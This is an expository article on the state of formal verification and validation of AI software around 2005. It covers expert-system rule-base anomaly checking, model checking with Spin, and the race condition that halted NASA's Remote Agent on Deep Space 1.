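# Verification and validation of artificial intelligence systems: the state of formal methods as of 2005

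## What verification and validation of AI meant, and the methods available by 2005

Verification and validation (V&V) of artificial intelligence means checking AI software before people rely on it. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written description of what it should do. Validation checks that the system, and therefore its specification, meets its users' needs. By 2005 researchers, many of them at NASA, had tried various techniques on expert systems, spacecraft controllers, rovers and neural networks. Several were formal methods, which use mathematical logic to prove or disprove that a system has a given property.

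Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, used an engineering shorthand taken from earlier work by O'Keefe and O'Leary, in which verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, made a more practical distinction. Verification covers anything a machine can evaluate, and validation is left to people, who must compare the system with what they had in mind. By that definition, almost all the formal work of the period was verification.

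A landing accident in 1993 shows how software can pass verification but fail validation. On the Airbus A320, ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift after landing) and thrust reversers must stay shut in the air, so the braking logic waits for signs that the aircraft has landed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the spoilers would extend only if a load of at least 6,300 kg pressed on each of the two main landing gears, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the load on both gears.

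The crew came in fast, in heavy rain and with a tailwind, banked slightly to the right. The right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the pilots could not override the lock. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two people. The commission also faulted the crew for their speed and for not breaking off the landing. But the aircraft was serviceable, and the logic did what its conditions required. Checking the code against those conditions would have found no error, because the mistake was in the conditions themselves.

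### What counted as AI, and what it was supposed to do

Rushby's 1988 report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, defined AI software as software that uses heuristic search to do things previously thought to need human judgment, knowledge or intelligence. In practice, the label covered several kinds of system. Expert systems apply if-then rules, usually elicited from a specialist. In 2000, Knauf and colleagues still called rule-based systems the most common kind of AI in real use. Planners search for a series of actions to reach a goal. Diagnosis engines compare sensor readings with a model of a device to infer which part has failed. Agents choose their own actions in an environment they do not fully control. Neural networks, which were then small by later standards, learn numerical relations from examples.

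Many of these systems had no adequate specification to verify them against. Rushby pointed out that an AI system's failures in service might go unnoticed because its users did not know the correct output. For example, a wrong diagnosis of an engine fault can look reasonable until someone takes the engine apart.

Rushby proposed splitting the requirements into two kinds. Requirements such as input formats and speed can be specified conventionally. Competence is harder to specify, but it is often possible to state the minimum acceptable performance even when nobody can define the ideal. One example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan was hard to define or recognise, but the minimum requirement was precise. The aircraft's balance had to stay within set limits while crews moved and dropped the load in flight, and another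 program could calculate whether it did. Much of the formal work on AI takes the same approach, verifying that behaviour stays within a limit and leaving its quality to be judged by other evidence.

Software that learns from data can fail validation badly when accuracy on that data takes the place of a specification. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method, trained on the same kind of data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care and that care lowered their risk, but sending them home because of this pattern would have been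 dangerous. The researchers decided against using the neural networks, reasoning that they must have learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see.

### Why AI was hard to check, and the claim that it could be done anyway

Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in *Advances in Computers* in 2005, organised the problem around the features of AI software. The most obvious feature is complexity. An autonomous program must respond to an enormous range of situations, and its response may depend on a long history, so tests cover only a small part of these possibilities. Remote Agent, a NASA spacecraft controller, froze in flight in 1999 after a year of testing. Running a copy of the program on a second computer does not help much, because both copies have the same design errors.

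AI software is also often declarative. A declarative program holds facts and relations (measles causes spots, measles causes a temperature) from which a separate reasoning engine draws conclusions, whereas a conventional program sets out the steps of a task in order. In a small example by Menzies and Pecheur, the engine can use one set of facts about diseases, without rewriting, to answer which illness fits the symptoms, what might explain spots, and which further symptom would tell measles from gastric infection. The drawback is that behaviour emerges from many statements in combination. Pecheur noted that a statement that is too weak allows improper behaviour, and one that is too strong may leave no possible behaviour at all.

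Menzies and Pecheur nonetheless saw some advantages in declarative models. The engine runs the high-level description itself, so the description cannot diverge from the code as a design document can. It is also often abstract enough for a verification tool to read after a simple translation.

Nondeterminism means that several executions are possible. External nondeterminism comes from the environment, through inputs such as sensor readings, messages and user commands, which a tester can choose. Internal nondeterminism comes from the system itself, either from random choices or from running several threads (sequences of instructions that share the computer) in an order set by the scheduler. A tester does not normally control these internal choices, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. One remedy is to modify the program so that the tester can see and control them, which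 turns them into external choices.

The last feature is adaptation. A system that learns in service changes its own logic, which may invalidate an earlier approval. For these systems, the survey offered criteria such as how quickly learning stabilizes and whether repeated runs produce the same result.

Menzies and Pecheur were still optimistic. They argued that AI software is still software, and that general software engineering methods, together with methods that exploit the special structure of AI programs, were already enough to verify and validate it. Developers, they wrote, "should not be afraid of AI". A survey can show that methods exist, but judging whether they were enough requires looking at particular systems, to see whether a method could handle a system at its real size, what it found, and what it left unexamined.

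### Testing, run-time monitoring and static analysis

A tester writes scenarios, each a sequence of inputs with the expected outputs, and runs the program on them in a harness that reports any mismatch. Testing requires no mathematics, only a good understanding of the system, but on complex projects it commonly uses more resources than development. Because tests run the real program, a failure is solid evidence of an error, but a pass shows only that the program behaved correctly in that run. If the program is internally nondeterministic, the same scenario could still fail on another run.

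Testers can also sample inputs from an operational profile, an estimate of how often each input will occur in service. Menzies and Pecheur described a study by Pasquini that compared a correct profile with three increasingly faulty ones. The faults distorted the reliability estimates after a few tests, but the distortion was much smaller after 100 tests and negligible after 1,000. However, the system Pasquini studied was not a complex AI, and Menzies and Pecheur expected AI to need far more tests than many projects could run.

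Run-time monitoring checks a program's execution against a list of properties. A tool inserts instructions into the program that report events as it runs, such as a command sent or a lock taken. An observer compares the stream of events with the properties, either live or afterwards from a log. Java PathExplorer did this for Java programs. Monitoring needs little computing power, so it scales to very large systems, and a live monitor can trigger a recovery when something goes wrong. The engineer has to state the properties precisely but does not have to build a model of the program.

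The verdict covers only the runs that took place, although some algorithms also look for patterns that tend to cause errors on other runs, such as two threads using the same variable without a lock. These algorithms can warn of a fault that has not yet happened, but they can also produce false positives, which are warnings about errors that could never occur.

Static analysis examines source code without running it. One form, abstract interpretation, calculates an approximate range for each variable at each point in the program. If the analysis can show that an index always lies between 0 and 9, then using it to look up an entry in a ten-item list is safe on every execution. If it can only show that the index lies between 0 and 12, it must issue a warning, even if the program never reaches the higher values. PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool for C and Ada, coloured code green where it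 was free of the errors the tool checked for, red where an error was certain, orange where the analysis was inconclusive and grey where the code was unreachable.

A green verdict is stronger than any number of passed tests, but it covers only generic faults such as division by zero, not whether a planner's plans make sense. The tool is easy to start, but it takes skill to isolate a piece of code it can handle and then adjust the analysis until users can pick out the real errors from the orange warnings, most of which are spurious.

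### Model checking and temporal logic

Model checking needs a model of the system and a property to check. The model defines what makes up a state, which states the system can start in and which moves lead from one state to another. In its simplest form, as Pecheur described it, the checker begins at the initial states and applies every possible move, recording the states it has visited so that it does not explore them again. It stops when it finds a violation or when no new states remain. If it finds a violation, it provides a counterexample, the execution that leads to the violation, so the programmer can see how the failure happens. Two of the best-known checkers are Spin, which visits states one at a time, and SMV, a symbolic checker that manipulates whole sets of states at once, represented by logical conditions.

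Properties usually concern behaviour over time, and model checkers commonly take them in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Read as | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | next p | p holds in the next state |
| □p | always p | p holds now and in every later state |
| ◇p | eventually p | p holds now or in some later state |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

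"Every request is eventually answered" is written □(request → ◇answer). Here ◇answer means that an answer comes now or later, and □ means that the implication holds at every moment. Without the □, the formula would cover only a request made in the first state. In a finite model, a counterexample is an execution that reaches a request and then loops forever through states with no answer. Run-time monitoring cannot establish this kind of failure, because after any finite wait the answer might still come, so in practice a monitor needs a deadline.

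Temporal logic formulas soon become hard to read. Expressing "The lift door opens at most twice between the source floor and the destination floor" takes several nested "until" operators. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett therefore catalogued common patterns in near-English, with their translations into logic, so that engineers could fill in the blanks.

The search is automatic, but it still requires manual work. Menzies and Pecheur divided the effort into writing the model and the properties, running the checker, and rewriting the model when the run takes too long. Rewriting requires someone who knows both the tool and the application, since a careless simplification can remove a detail that matters.

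A pass in model checking means that the property holds in every reachable state of the model, and the result applies to the system only as far as the model is faithful to it. Pecheur gave the example of a property that holds for four components and fails for five. For this reason, some researchers preferred to call model checking a falsification method, good for proving systems wrong.

### State-space explosion

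Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter into private storage, adds one there, and writes the result back. The counter should end at 2. The scheduler can interleave the threads' six steps in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways, but only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right answer. In the other 18, both threads read 0 and both write 1. This is a race, meaning that the result depends on timing. Testing can easily miss it because a scheduler will usually let a thread get through three short steps without interruption, so test runs tend to give the right answer.

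The steps of n threads with k steps each can run in (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ orders. Three threads of three steps have 1,680 orders, four have 369,600, and ten have about 4 × 10²⁴. Many of these orders pass through the same states, and a model checker explores each state only once, so it does not need to follow every order. Each thread in the example is at one of four points, so two threads have 16 combinations of positions. But ten threads have 4¹⁰, about a million, and twenty have about a trillion, without counting the possible values of variables. This exponential growth, called the state-space explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

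Partial-order reduction avoids checking orders that make no difference. If two steps in different threads are independent, doing them in either order leads to the same state, so the checker need try only one order, provided the property does not depend on the state in between. In the counter example, adding one in private storage is independent of everything the other thread does, and the two reads are independent of each other. Only the writes conflict, with each other and with the other thread's read. That leaves four essentially different orders out of 20, and the race still appears among them. The size of the reduction depends on how many steps in different threads are independent and can be shown to be so.

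Abstraction replaces the system with a simpler model that keeps only the details relevant to the property being checked. An integer can take a vast number of values, but if the property depends only on its sign, the model needs just three: negative, zero and positive. This simplification loses information. The sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign, so the abstract model must allow all three results, including some that the real program never produces. Predicate abstraction applies the same idea to relations, replacing two unbounded numbers x and y with a single true-or-false variable for "x is less than y".

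Rushby, in *Disappearing Formal Methods*, a talk from 2000 and 2001, stated what such a model must guarantee. Write G for the system, P for the property, and Ĝ and P̂ for their abstract versions. The abstraction preserves the property if

Ĝ ⊨ P̂ implies G ⊨ P,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". A pass on the small model then counts for the real one. The converse need not hold: a counterexample in Ĝ may be spurious, and someone must check whether the real system can follow it. Analysts who simplify by hand, by deleting functions or limiting the number of components, often have no such guarantee in either direction. They can still find bugs that way. What they lose is the right to conclude anything from a clean result.

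### Theorem proving, and how the methods compare

In theorem proving, the user describes the design, its environment and the requirement in a formal logic, then builds a proof that the requirement follows, instead of searching through states. The computer checks the proof. The user usually works by induction, showing that a property holds in every reachable state by showing that it holds at the start and that no step can make it false.

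Most properties people care about are not inductive. Take a counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly goes up by 2. It never equals 7, but "not 7" fails the induction step because it is true of 5 and false of the next value, 7. The counter never reaches 5 either, but "not 7" does not rule it out. The user has to find a stronger statement, here "the counter is even", which is true at 0, stays true after every step and rules out 7. The proof then covers infinitely many states, which a simple state-by-state search could never finish checking. On a real design, finding the stronger statements can take many rounds. Rushby added that a failed attempt is hard to interpret, since either the design or the proof may be at fault. The survey judged theorem proving suitable for small designs in the hands of verification experts, but noted that provers were getting better at automatically proving the simpler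 proof obligations (the formulas the user has to prove).

Menzies and Pecheur ordered the five methods on a scale adapted from Rushby: testing, run-time monitoring, static analysis, model checking and theorem proving. Methods later in the order tend to give stronger conclusions and require more expertise. They called this only a trend, and cited as an exception a NASA comparison which found that using static analysis well could take a deep understanding of its algorithms.

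The methods are also hard to rank on a single scale of strength. Testing examines a few behaviours of the real program, while model checking examines all the behaviours of a simplified model. Rushby reported that, in practice, exhaustively searching a simplified model finds more bugs. But it misses implementation details that appear only in the finished program. Pecheur therefore wanted to use both methods, with model checking to find concurrency errors early in the design and testing to find faults such as mismatched interfaces later.

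Adaptive systems fit this scheme least well. A proof or exhaustive search completed before launch applies to the program as it was then, and a learning system may have changed since. Pecheur suggested that the system could verify each change on board before applying it, but warned that the check would have to run within very tight time and memory limits.

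## Rule-based expert systems: searching the rules for contradictions and gaps

In a rule-based expert system, an inference engine applies a set of if-then rules, called the rule base, to the facts of a case. A rule fires when all its conditions hold. Its conclusion becomes a new fact, which may allow another rule to fire, so the final answer can depend on a long chain of rules. Some engines work forward from the facts until nothing new follows, while others start from a possible conclusion and look for rules and facts that would support it. If several rules could fire at once, the engine picks one by a fixed strategy, such as taking the first in the list.

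Knowledge engineers built an expert system by interviewing a specialist, turning the answers into rules, trying the system on some cases and changing the rules where it went wrong. Meseguer and Preece wrote in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation* (1996) that the engineers usually lacked a specification because nobody understood the task well enough at the start to write one. The specialists could not simply supply one, since people often cannot report accurately how they reach their judgments, according to psychological evidence cited by Rushby.

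Early validation compared programs with people. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatment for infections, a panel of experts judged a mix of its recommendations and those of nine people, who ranged from students to faculty members. The panel accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and at most 62.5% of any person's. The result was respectable but rested on ten cases. The developers of R1, which configured VAX computers, judged it ready after five rounds of tests, each on the ten most recent orders. Rushby reported that a year later a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them.

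### Four classes of anomaly

Another approach was to look for patterns that are suspicious in a rule base on any subject. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, traced this approach to a program that Stanford researchers wrote in 1982 to check the rules of ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment system. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, called these patterns anomalies and sorted them into redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency. An anomaly is a sign of a probable error, which someone who knows the subject has to confirm or rule out.

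Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), gave each class a condition in formal logic. Let R be the rule base and E a set of input facts that could occur together. A constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true at once, which the checker's user has to declare. Write F(R, E) for the final conclusions that R produces from E. In slightly simplified form, the conditions are:

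| Anomaly | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | For some rule r, F(R, E) = F(R − {r}, E) for every E | Removing r never changes the final conclusions |
| Ambivalence | For some E and some constraint C, R and E together yield every statement in C | A possible input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true |
| Circularity | For some E and some rule r with conclusion H, r cannot fire from E but can fire from E ∪ {H} | A rule's conclusion helps to satisfy its own conditions |
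| Deficiency | F(R, E) = ∅ for some E | A possible input leads to no final conclusion |

The following invented rule base for a water pump contains all four. The inputs are a leak, overheating, noise and a low tank, in any combination. The final conclusions are to sound the alarm, stop the pump and run the pump. As a constraint, the pump cannot both stop and run.

1. If there is a leak, sound the alarm.
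2. If the alarm sounds, stop the pump.
3. If the pump is overheating, stop it.
4. If the pump has to stop, sound the alarm.
5. If there is a leak and a noise, stop the pump.
6. If the tank is low, run the pump.

A checker can find the circularity by linking each rule's conditions to its conclusion and following the links. Rule 2 leads from the alarm to stopping the pump, and rule 4 leads from stopping the pump back to the alarm. The rules meet the formal condition for circularity because noise alone does not let rule 2 fire, but noise together with rule 2's own conclusion does, through rule 4. The loop may be harmless if the engine ignores conclusions it has already reached. However, KB-Reducer, a checker that Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, needs rules without loops for its other checks. Suppose the engineer decides that stopping the pump need not sound the alarm, and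 deletes rule 4.

KB-Reducer then works out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. The alarm has one set, {leak}. Stopping the pump has two, {leak} and {overheating}, and running it has one, {low tank}. Rule 5 would add {leak, noise} to the sets for stopping, but a leak is already enough through rules 1 and 2, so rule 5 is redundant. To find ambivalence, the checker combines the sets for stopping with the set for running. A leak with a low tank leads to both conclusions, and so does overheating with a low tank.

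Finding deficiencies requires a different search. COVER, a checker developed by Preece and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal, tries combinations of inputs, starting with the smallest, and reports those that lead to no conclusion. In the pump example, there are 15 combinations of one or more inputs, and only noise by itself leads to no conclusion. Whether this is an error depends on the pump, since giving no advice may be correct if some noise is normal.

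Many early checkers compared rules two at a time. They would have missed the redundant rule here, because only a chain of two other rules makes it unnecessary. They would also have missed the contradiction, because they looked for rules that drew opposite conclusions from the same conditions, and no rule for stopping the pump shares its condition with the rule for running it. Rushby criticised such pairwise checks in 1988, using a five-rule example in which a single fact led through two chains to a statement and its negation. Following Ginsberg, he also pointed out that rules can conflict even when they are logically consistent, meaning that they could all be true in some situation. The pump rules are all true of an idle pump with no leak and a full tank, but they conflict for other inputs. A useful check therefore has to cover every possible input.

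Following every chain of rules can take a lot of computation. Each input may be true, false or irrelevant to a conclusion, so n inputs give up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. But no one writes enough rules by hand to distinguish that many cases. For a base of 570 rules, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 sets of inputs in ten hours of computing time. This was acceptable for a check that could run unattended.

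### How many alarms were real errors

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. MMU-FDIR diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, NASA's jet backpack for astronauts. TAPES recommended adhesive tapes for 3M, NEURON diagnosed neurological disorders, DISPLAN planned patients' care for the UK health service, and DMS1 diagnosed equipment faults for Bell Canada. According to O'Leary's *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* (1994), the runs took from about six minutes to just over three hours.

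COVER found real mistakes in MMU-FDIR and DISPLAN. One rule in MMU-FDIR could never fire because it required the automatic attitude hold to be off and the gyro to be on, which was impossible. The rule should have required the attitude hold to be on. In DISPLAN, one rule gave "going home" the value "no" for homeless patients, while another marked every home-assessment category, including "going home", as irrelevant for them. The same item therefore received two incompatible values.

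Many other alarms were false. Menzies and Pecheur tabulated how many of the reported anomalies of three kinds were true errors. A subsumed rule, in the first row, is redundant because it only adds conditions to those of another rule with the same conclusion. The table omits MMU-FDIR and NEURON, which had no anomalies of these kinds.

| Anomaly | TAPES | DISPLAN | DMS1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
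| Subsumed rules | 5 of 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 59 | 14 of 73 (19%) |
| Missing rules | 16 of 16 | 17 of 59 | none | 33 of 75 (44%) |
| Circularity | none | 20 of 24 | none | 20 of 24 (83%) |

Most of the false alarms about subsumed rules came from DMS1, whose designers had relied on the order of the rules. For example, one rule matched a pattern of four warning lamps, and a later rule matched three of the same four. The engine always used the first rule that applied, so it reached the three-lamp rule only when the fourth lamp was off. COVER did not take this order into account, because it examined the rules as plain logical statements. Relying on the order was still a weakness, since anyone who rearranged the rules could change the system's advice without noticing. The developers left the rules alone because stating the hidden condition would have complicated them.

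False alarms about missing rules often concerned cases that made no practical sense or in which the system was meant to do nothing. COVER reported, for example, that DMS1 lacked a rule for replacing a fuse that had not blown. Menzies and Pecheur's table lists no missing-rule anomalies for DMS1, but Preece and Shinghal described this one, so the true proportion of errors was probably below 44%. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* raises the broader objection that most possible input patterns may never occur in practice, and that experts' answers become speculative for patterns outside their experience.

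The 83% error rate for circularity is doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with Preece and Shinghal's listing of circularity among the three least informative alarms, because designers sometimes wanted a loop. Preece's later review, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (2001), gives only four circularities for DISPLAN. It also gives 16 deficiencies for TAPES and 17 for DISPLAN, which match Menzies and Pecheur's counts of errors, not of alarms. Four of the 24 loops may therefore have been errors and the other 20 intentional, which would make the error rate 17%.

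A checker could not safely repair a rule base by itself. If COVER had deleted every subsumed rule in DMS1, it would have removed the more specific rules and left technicians with the wrong repair instructions in some cases. But someone who knew the equipment could reasonably read through all 59 warnings about DMS1's roughly 1,060 rules and other objects. The fastest checks were also the most useful. They looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy, conclusions that no rule or goal used, and inputs that no rule used. These checks took time roughly proportional to the number of rules, and what they found was very often a real error.

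These ratios do not show how many errors the checker missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults in a system and count how many a method finds. Preece's review covered three such experiments:

- At the University of Minnesota, a simple checker that compared pairs of rules found between 19% and 38% of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which they were introduced. Tests based on the system's intended functions found between 62% and 92%. However, the system had only 41 rules and was small enough to test exhaustively, which favoured testing.
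- SAIC, a US contractor, asked developers and specialists to find faults in two nuclear-power systems. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false reports. Those using an improved version of COVER found 59% of the faults.
- At the University of Savoie, researchers planted faults in three copies of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. They then used two anomaly checkers and a program that generated test cases. Together the three tools found at least 61% of the faults in each copy, and more than one tool found the same fault less than 29% of the time.

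The Savoie result is a good argument for combining methods, but it also means all three tools together could miss up to 39% of the faults. Preece considered the evidence sparse overall, and almost impossible to combine because each study used different systems and a different checker.

### Whether anyone could specify expert knowledge

Anomaly checking appealed to researchers partly because it did not need a specification. Much of the research assumed that expert systems were too hard to specify for any practical method to depend on a specification. Preece's review set out the reasoning. People use these systems for ill-defined problems, so the requirements will be ill-defined too, and a knowledge engineer may have to work with users who cannot state their needs and experts who cannot explain what they know. Rushby reported a more radical view among AI purists, who objected to any requirement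 of consistency or completeness on the grounds that people do not behave that way. He thought this might be acceptable in research but not in a system that advises pilots in an emergency.

Meseguer and Preece replied that without a specification there is nothing to verify against. Even anomaly checkers, which seem to work without one, assume a requirement that applies to every rule base, such as freedom from contradiction. Meeting that requirement is only weak evidence that the system's answers are right. They compared anomaly checking to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the computer to store. This is worth knowing, but the program could still calculate the wrong thing every time.

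Rushby had already shown the value of even a small specification, using a textbook expert system that bags groceries. Suppose that a bag may break at 30 pounds, so every bag must stay below that weight. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small items up to 2 pounds. A bag is full when it holds six large items, twelve medium or twenty-four small, or an equivalent mixture. An empty bag meets the weight requirement, so we only need to show that no rule can take a bag that meets it to 30 pounds or more.

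The rule for large items adds one only to a bag that holds at most five others, all large, so the total cannot exceed 5 × 4 + 4 = 24 pounds. The rule for medium items gives at most 11 × 2 + 2 = 24 pounds. But the rule for small items allows another one in any bag that is not full, so a bag holding fourteen small items that weigh 28 pounds can take a fifteenth and reach 30. This rule is unsafe, but it need not contradict, duplicate or depend on any other, so an anomaly checker could miss it. Testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs.

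The requirement in this proof covers only the weight of the bag, so it could be written without defining a well-packed bag. This largely answers the objection that expertise resists specification, at least for safety limits, but not for the quality of a diagnosis or a plan. In 1994, Preece noted that most attempts to prove properties of rule-based programs had dealt with toy problems, such as this one and noughts and crosses, and had still taken a great deal of effort. Meseguer and Preece accepted that specifications could be costly and that some tasks could not yet be specified, and suggested that developers of complex systems might specify separate aspects instead of the whole. By 2001, Preece knew of no data on how effective formal proof was for expert systems, so the case for it rested on argument and small examples.

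Rushby also doubted that rules were the right thing to check. He described two systems, reported by Pearce, for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in the rules, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. For the second, a program generated 75 rules from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 failures, and development took half as long. This was only one comparison. The second approach also let engineers inspect the model, which was easier to understand than the rules.

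## The Remote Agent executive: a deadlock in space and model checking

Remote Agent sent its commands directly to a spacecraft, whereas most expert systems advised a person, who could ignore a bad answer. It also ran many activities at once, so it could fail through bad timing even if all its information about the spacecraft was correct. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft.

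Operators normally send a probe a detailed sequence of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues listed just two for the flight in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The planner turned such goals into a schedule of activities, such as photographing asteroids to work out the probe's position. The executive carried out the schedule, breaking each activity into commands. Livingstone, the diagnosis engine, inferred from sensor readings which parts had failed and suggested repairs. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan.

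The mission's safety did not depend on any of this working, because a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

### Tasks, locks and the daemon

The executive was a multi-threaded Lisp program, so several tasks could run at the same time. A task often needed some condition to hold while it worked, and these conditions could conflict. For example, one task might need the camera on to take pictures while another needed it off. To prevent such conflicts, a task had to enter the condition it needed in a lock table before trying to achieve it. Once the condition held, the task did its main work and released the lock.

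A condition could still fail while the task was running, for instance because a switch changed state unexpectedly. The executive therefore kept a database of the conditions that currently held on board. A background thread called the daemon looked for mismatches between this database and the lock table, such as when the lock table recorded that a task had locked and achieved "camera on" but the database recorded the camera as off. The daemon slept most of the time, and any change to the lock table or the database sent a signal, called an event, to wake it. When it found a mismatch, it interrupted the tasks that relied on the broken condition and started a recovery.

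### The 1997 study

In *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft*, Lowry, Havelund and Penix (1997) argued that AI controllers raised questions that the testing methods used for conventional spacecraft could not answer. They proposed applying model checking to the executive, and their group at Ames did so in April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues described that study and a second one, done after the flight, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

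The group used Spin, a model checker from Bell Labs. Holzmann (1997) reports in *The Model Checker SPIN* that people had already used it to find design errors in systems ranging from abstract distributed algorithms to detailed code for telephone exchanges. Spin takes a model written in its own language, Promela, in which processes run in parallel, share variables and pass messages through channels of limited size. It then explores the orders in which the processes can take their steps.

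The study covered the executive's core services for managing locks, about 3,000 lines of Lisp. The group rewrote them by hand as a 500-line Promela model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions so that the search would finish. This took about 12 person-weeks over six weeks. Translation was part of the difficulty, because Lisp is a much richer language than Promela.

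They then checked two requirements. The release requirement was that a task gives up all its locks before it ends. To check it, they put an assertion at the end of each task, a statement that Spin tests whenever an execution reaches that point. The abort requirement was that if the database and the lock table disagree about a condition, every task that relies on it must end, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. In temporal logic this became

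□(condition broken → ◇tasks informed),

where "informed" meant, in effect, terminated.

Spin checks a formula like this by searching for an execution that satisfies its negation. Here the negation is

◇(condition broken ∧ □¬tasks informed),

meaning that at some point a condition breaks and from then on the tasks never learn of it. Spin turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that accepts exactly the infinite executions that fit the formula. It runs the automaton in step with the model, generating states as it goes. If the automaton accepts any execution of the model, that execution is a counterexample. If it accepts none, the requirement holds throughout the model.

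The checking took about a week, very little of it computing time. Depending on the version of the model, Spin typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, used 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and finished in half a second to 20 seconds. It used partial-order reduction and compressed the stored states.

This uncovered five errors. One broke the release requirement, three broke the abort requirement, and the last was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice instead of once. The first four came from threads interleaving in ways the programmers had not expected.

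In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, leaving the lock in the table after the task ended. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code, so that an interrupt there would trigger the release, but they had not protected the release itself. They said the study had exposed a major design flaw and found errors they would probably not have found otherwise.

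### The missed event

The mistake behind one of the three abort errors later stopped Remote Agent in flight. An event could wake the daemon only if the daemon was asleep, so the executive counted events to catch any that arrived while the daemon was busy. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the current count with the one it had stored earlier. If the count had changed, the daemon repeated its loop and checked the lock table again.

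This precaution leaves a gap between the comparison and the moment when the daemon falls asleep. In the following execution, the counts are invented but the order of steps is the one Spin found:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the software | Current count | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the lock table and finds no mismatch | | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Compares the counts, which are equal, so the next step is to sleep | | 7 | 7 |
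| 3 | | A locked condition breaks, and the database signals an event | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 8 | 7 |

The event in step 3 has no waking effect because the daemon is still awake, and the increased count goes unnoticed because the daemon has already compared the counts. The daemon then sleeps while a task continues to rely on a broken condition. An event before step 2 would have made the counts differ, so the daemon would have checked again, and an event after step 4 would have woken it normally.

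Havelund's group suggested putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another thread that could interfere. Step 3 then cannot fall between steps 2 and 4. The event must come either before the comparison, which detects it, or after the daemon falls asleep, when it wakes the daemon. The critical section must end at the instant the daemon falls asleep, or the other threads could never run to wake it.

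A tester could easily miss this error. The event has to arrive in a very short interval, and a run in which it arrives slightly earlier or later looks normal. Even when the event arrives in that interval, the daemon recovers as soon as any other event wakes it, since it always checks the whole table. Spin found the error because it also explores the executions in which no other event ever comes.

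### The failure in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday, May 17, 1999. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), the start was confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one, but operational constraints had forced them to compress the experiment into two days. It went smoothly until about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as expected.

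The executive had stopped carrying out its plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy. The team sent the executive simple commands to collect more information, and then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that ran the plan.

Two threads were supposed to take turns, each waiting for an event from the other. On each loop, the first thread compared its stored count for event A with the current count. If the count had not changed, it waited for event A. It then stored the new count and signalled event B. The second thread waited for event B before signalling event A again. In flight, event A arrived after the first thread had compared the counts but before it began to wait. The first thread then waited for an event that had already happened, while the second waited for event B, which the first would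 signal only after its own wait ended. The threads were deadlocked, meaning that each was waiting for the other and neither could continue.

In the 1997 error, any later change to the lock table or the database would have woken the daemon. Here, the sleeping thread's only source of events was also stuck, so one missed event stopped the plan permanently.

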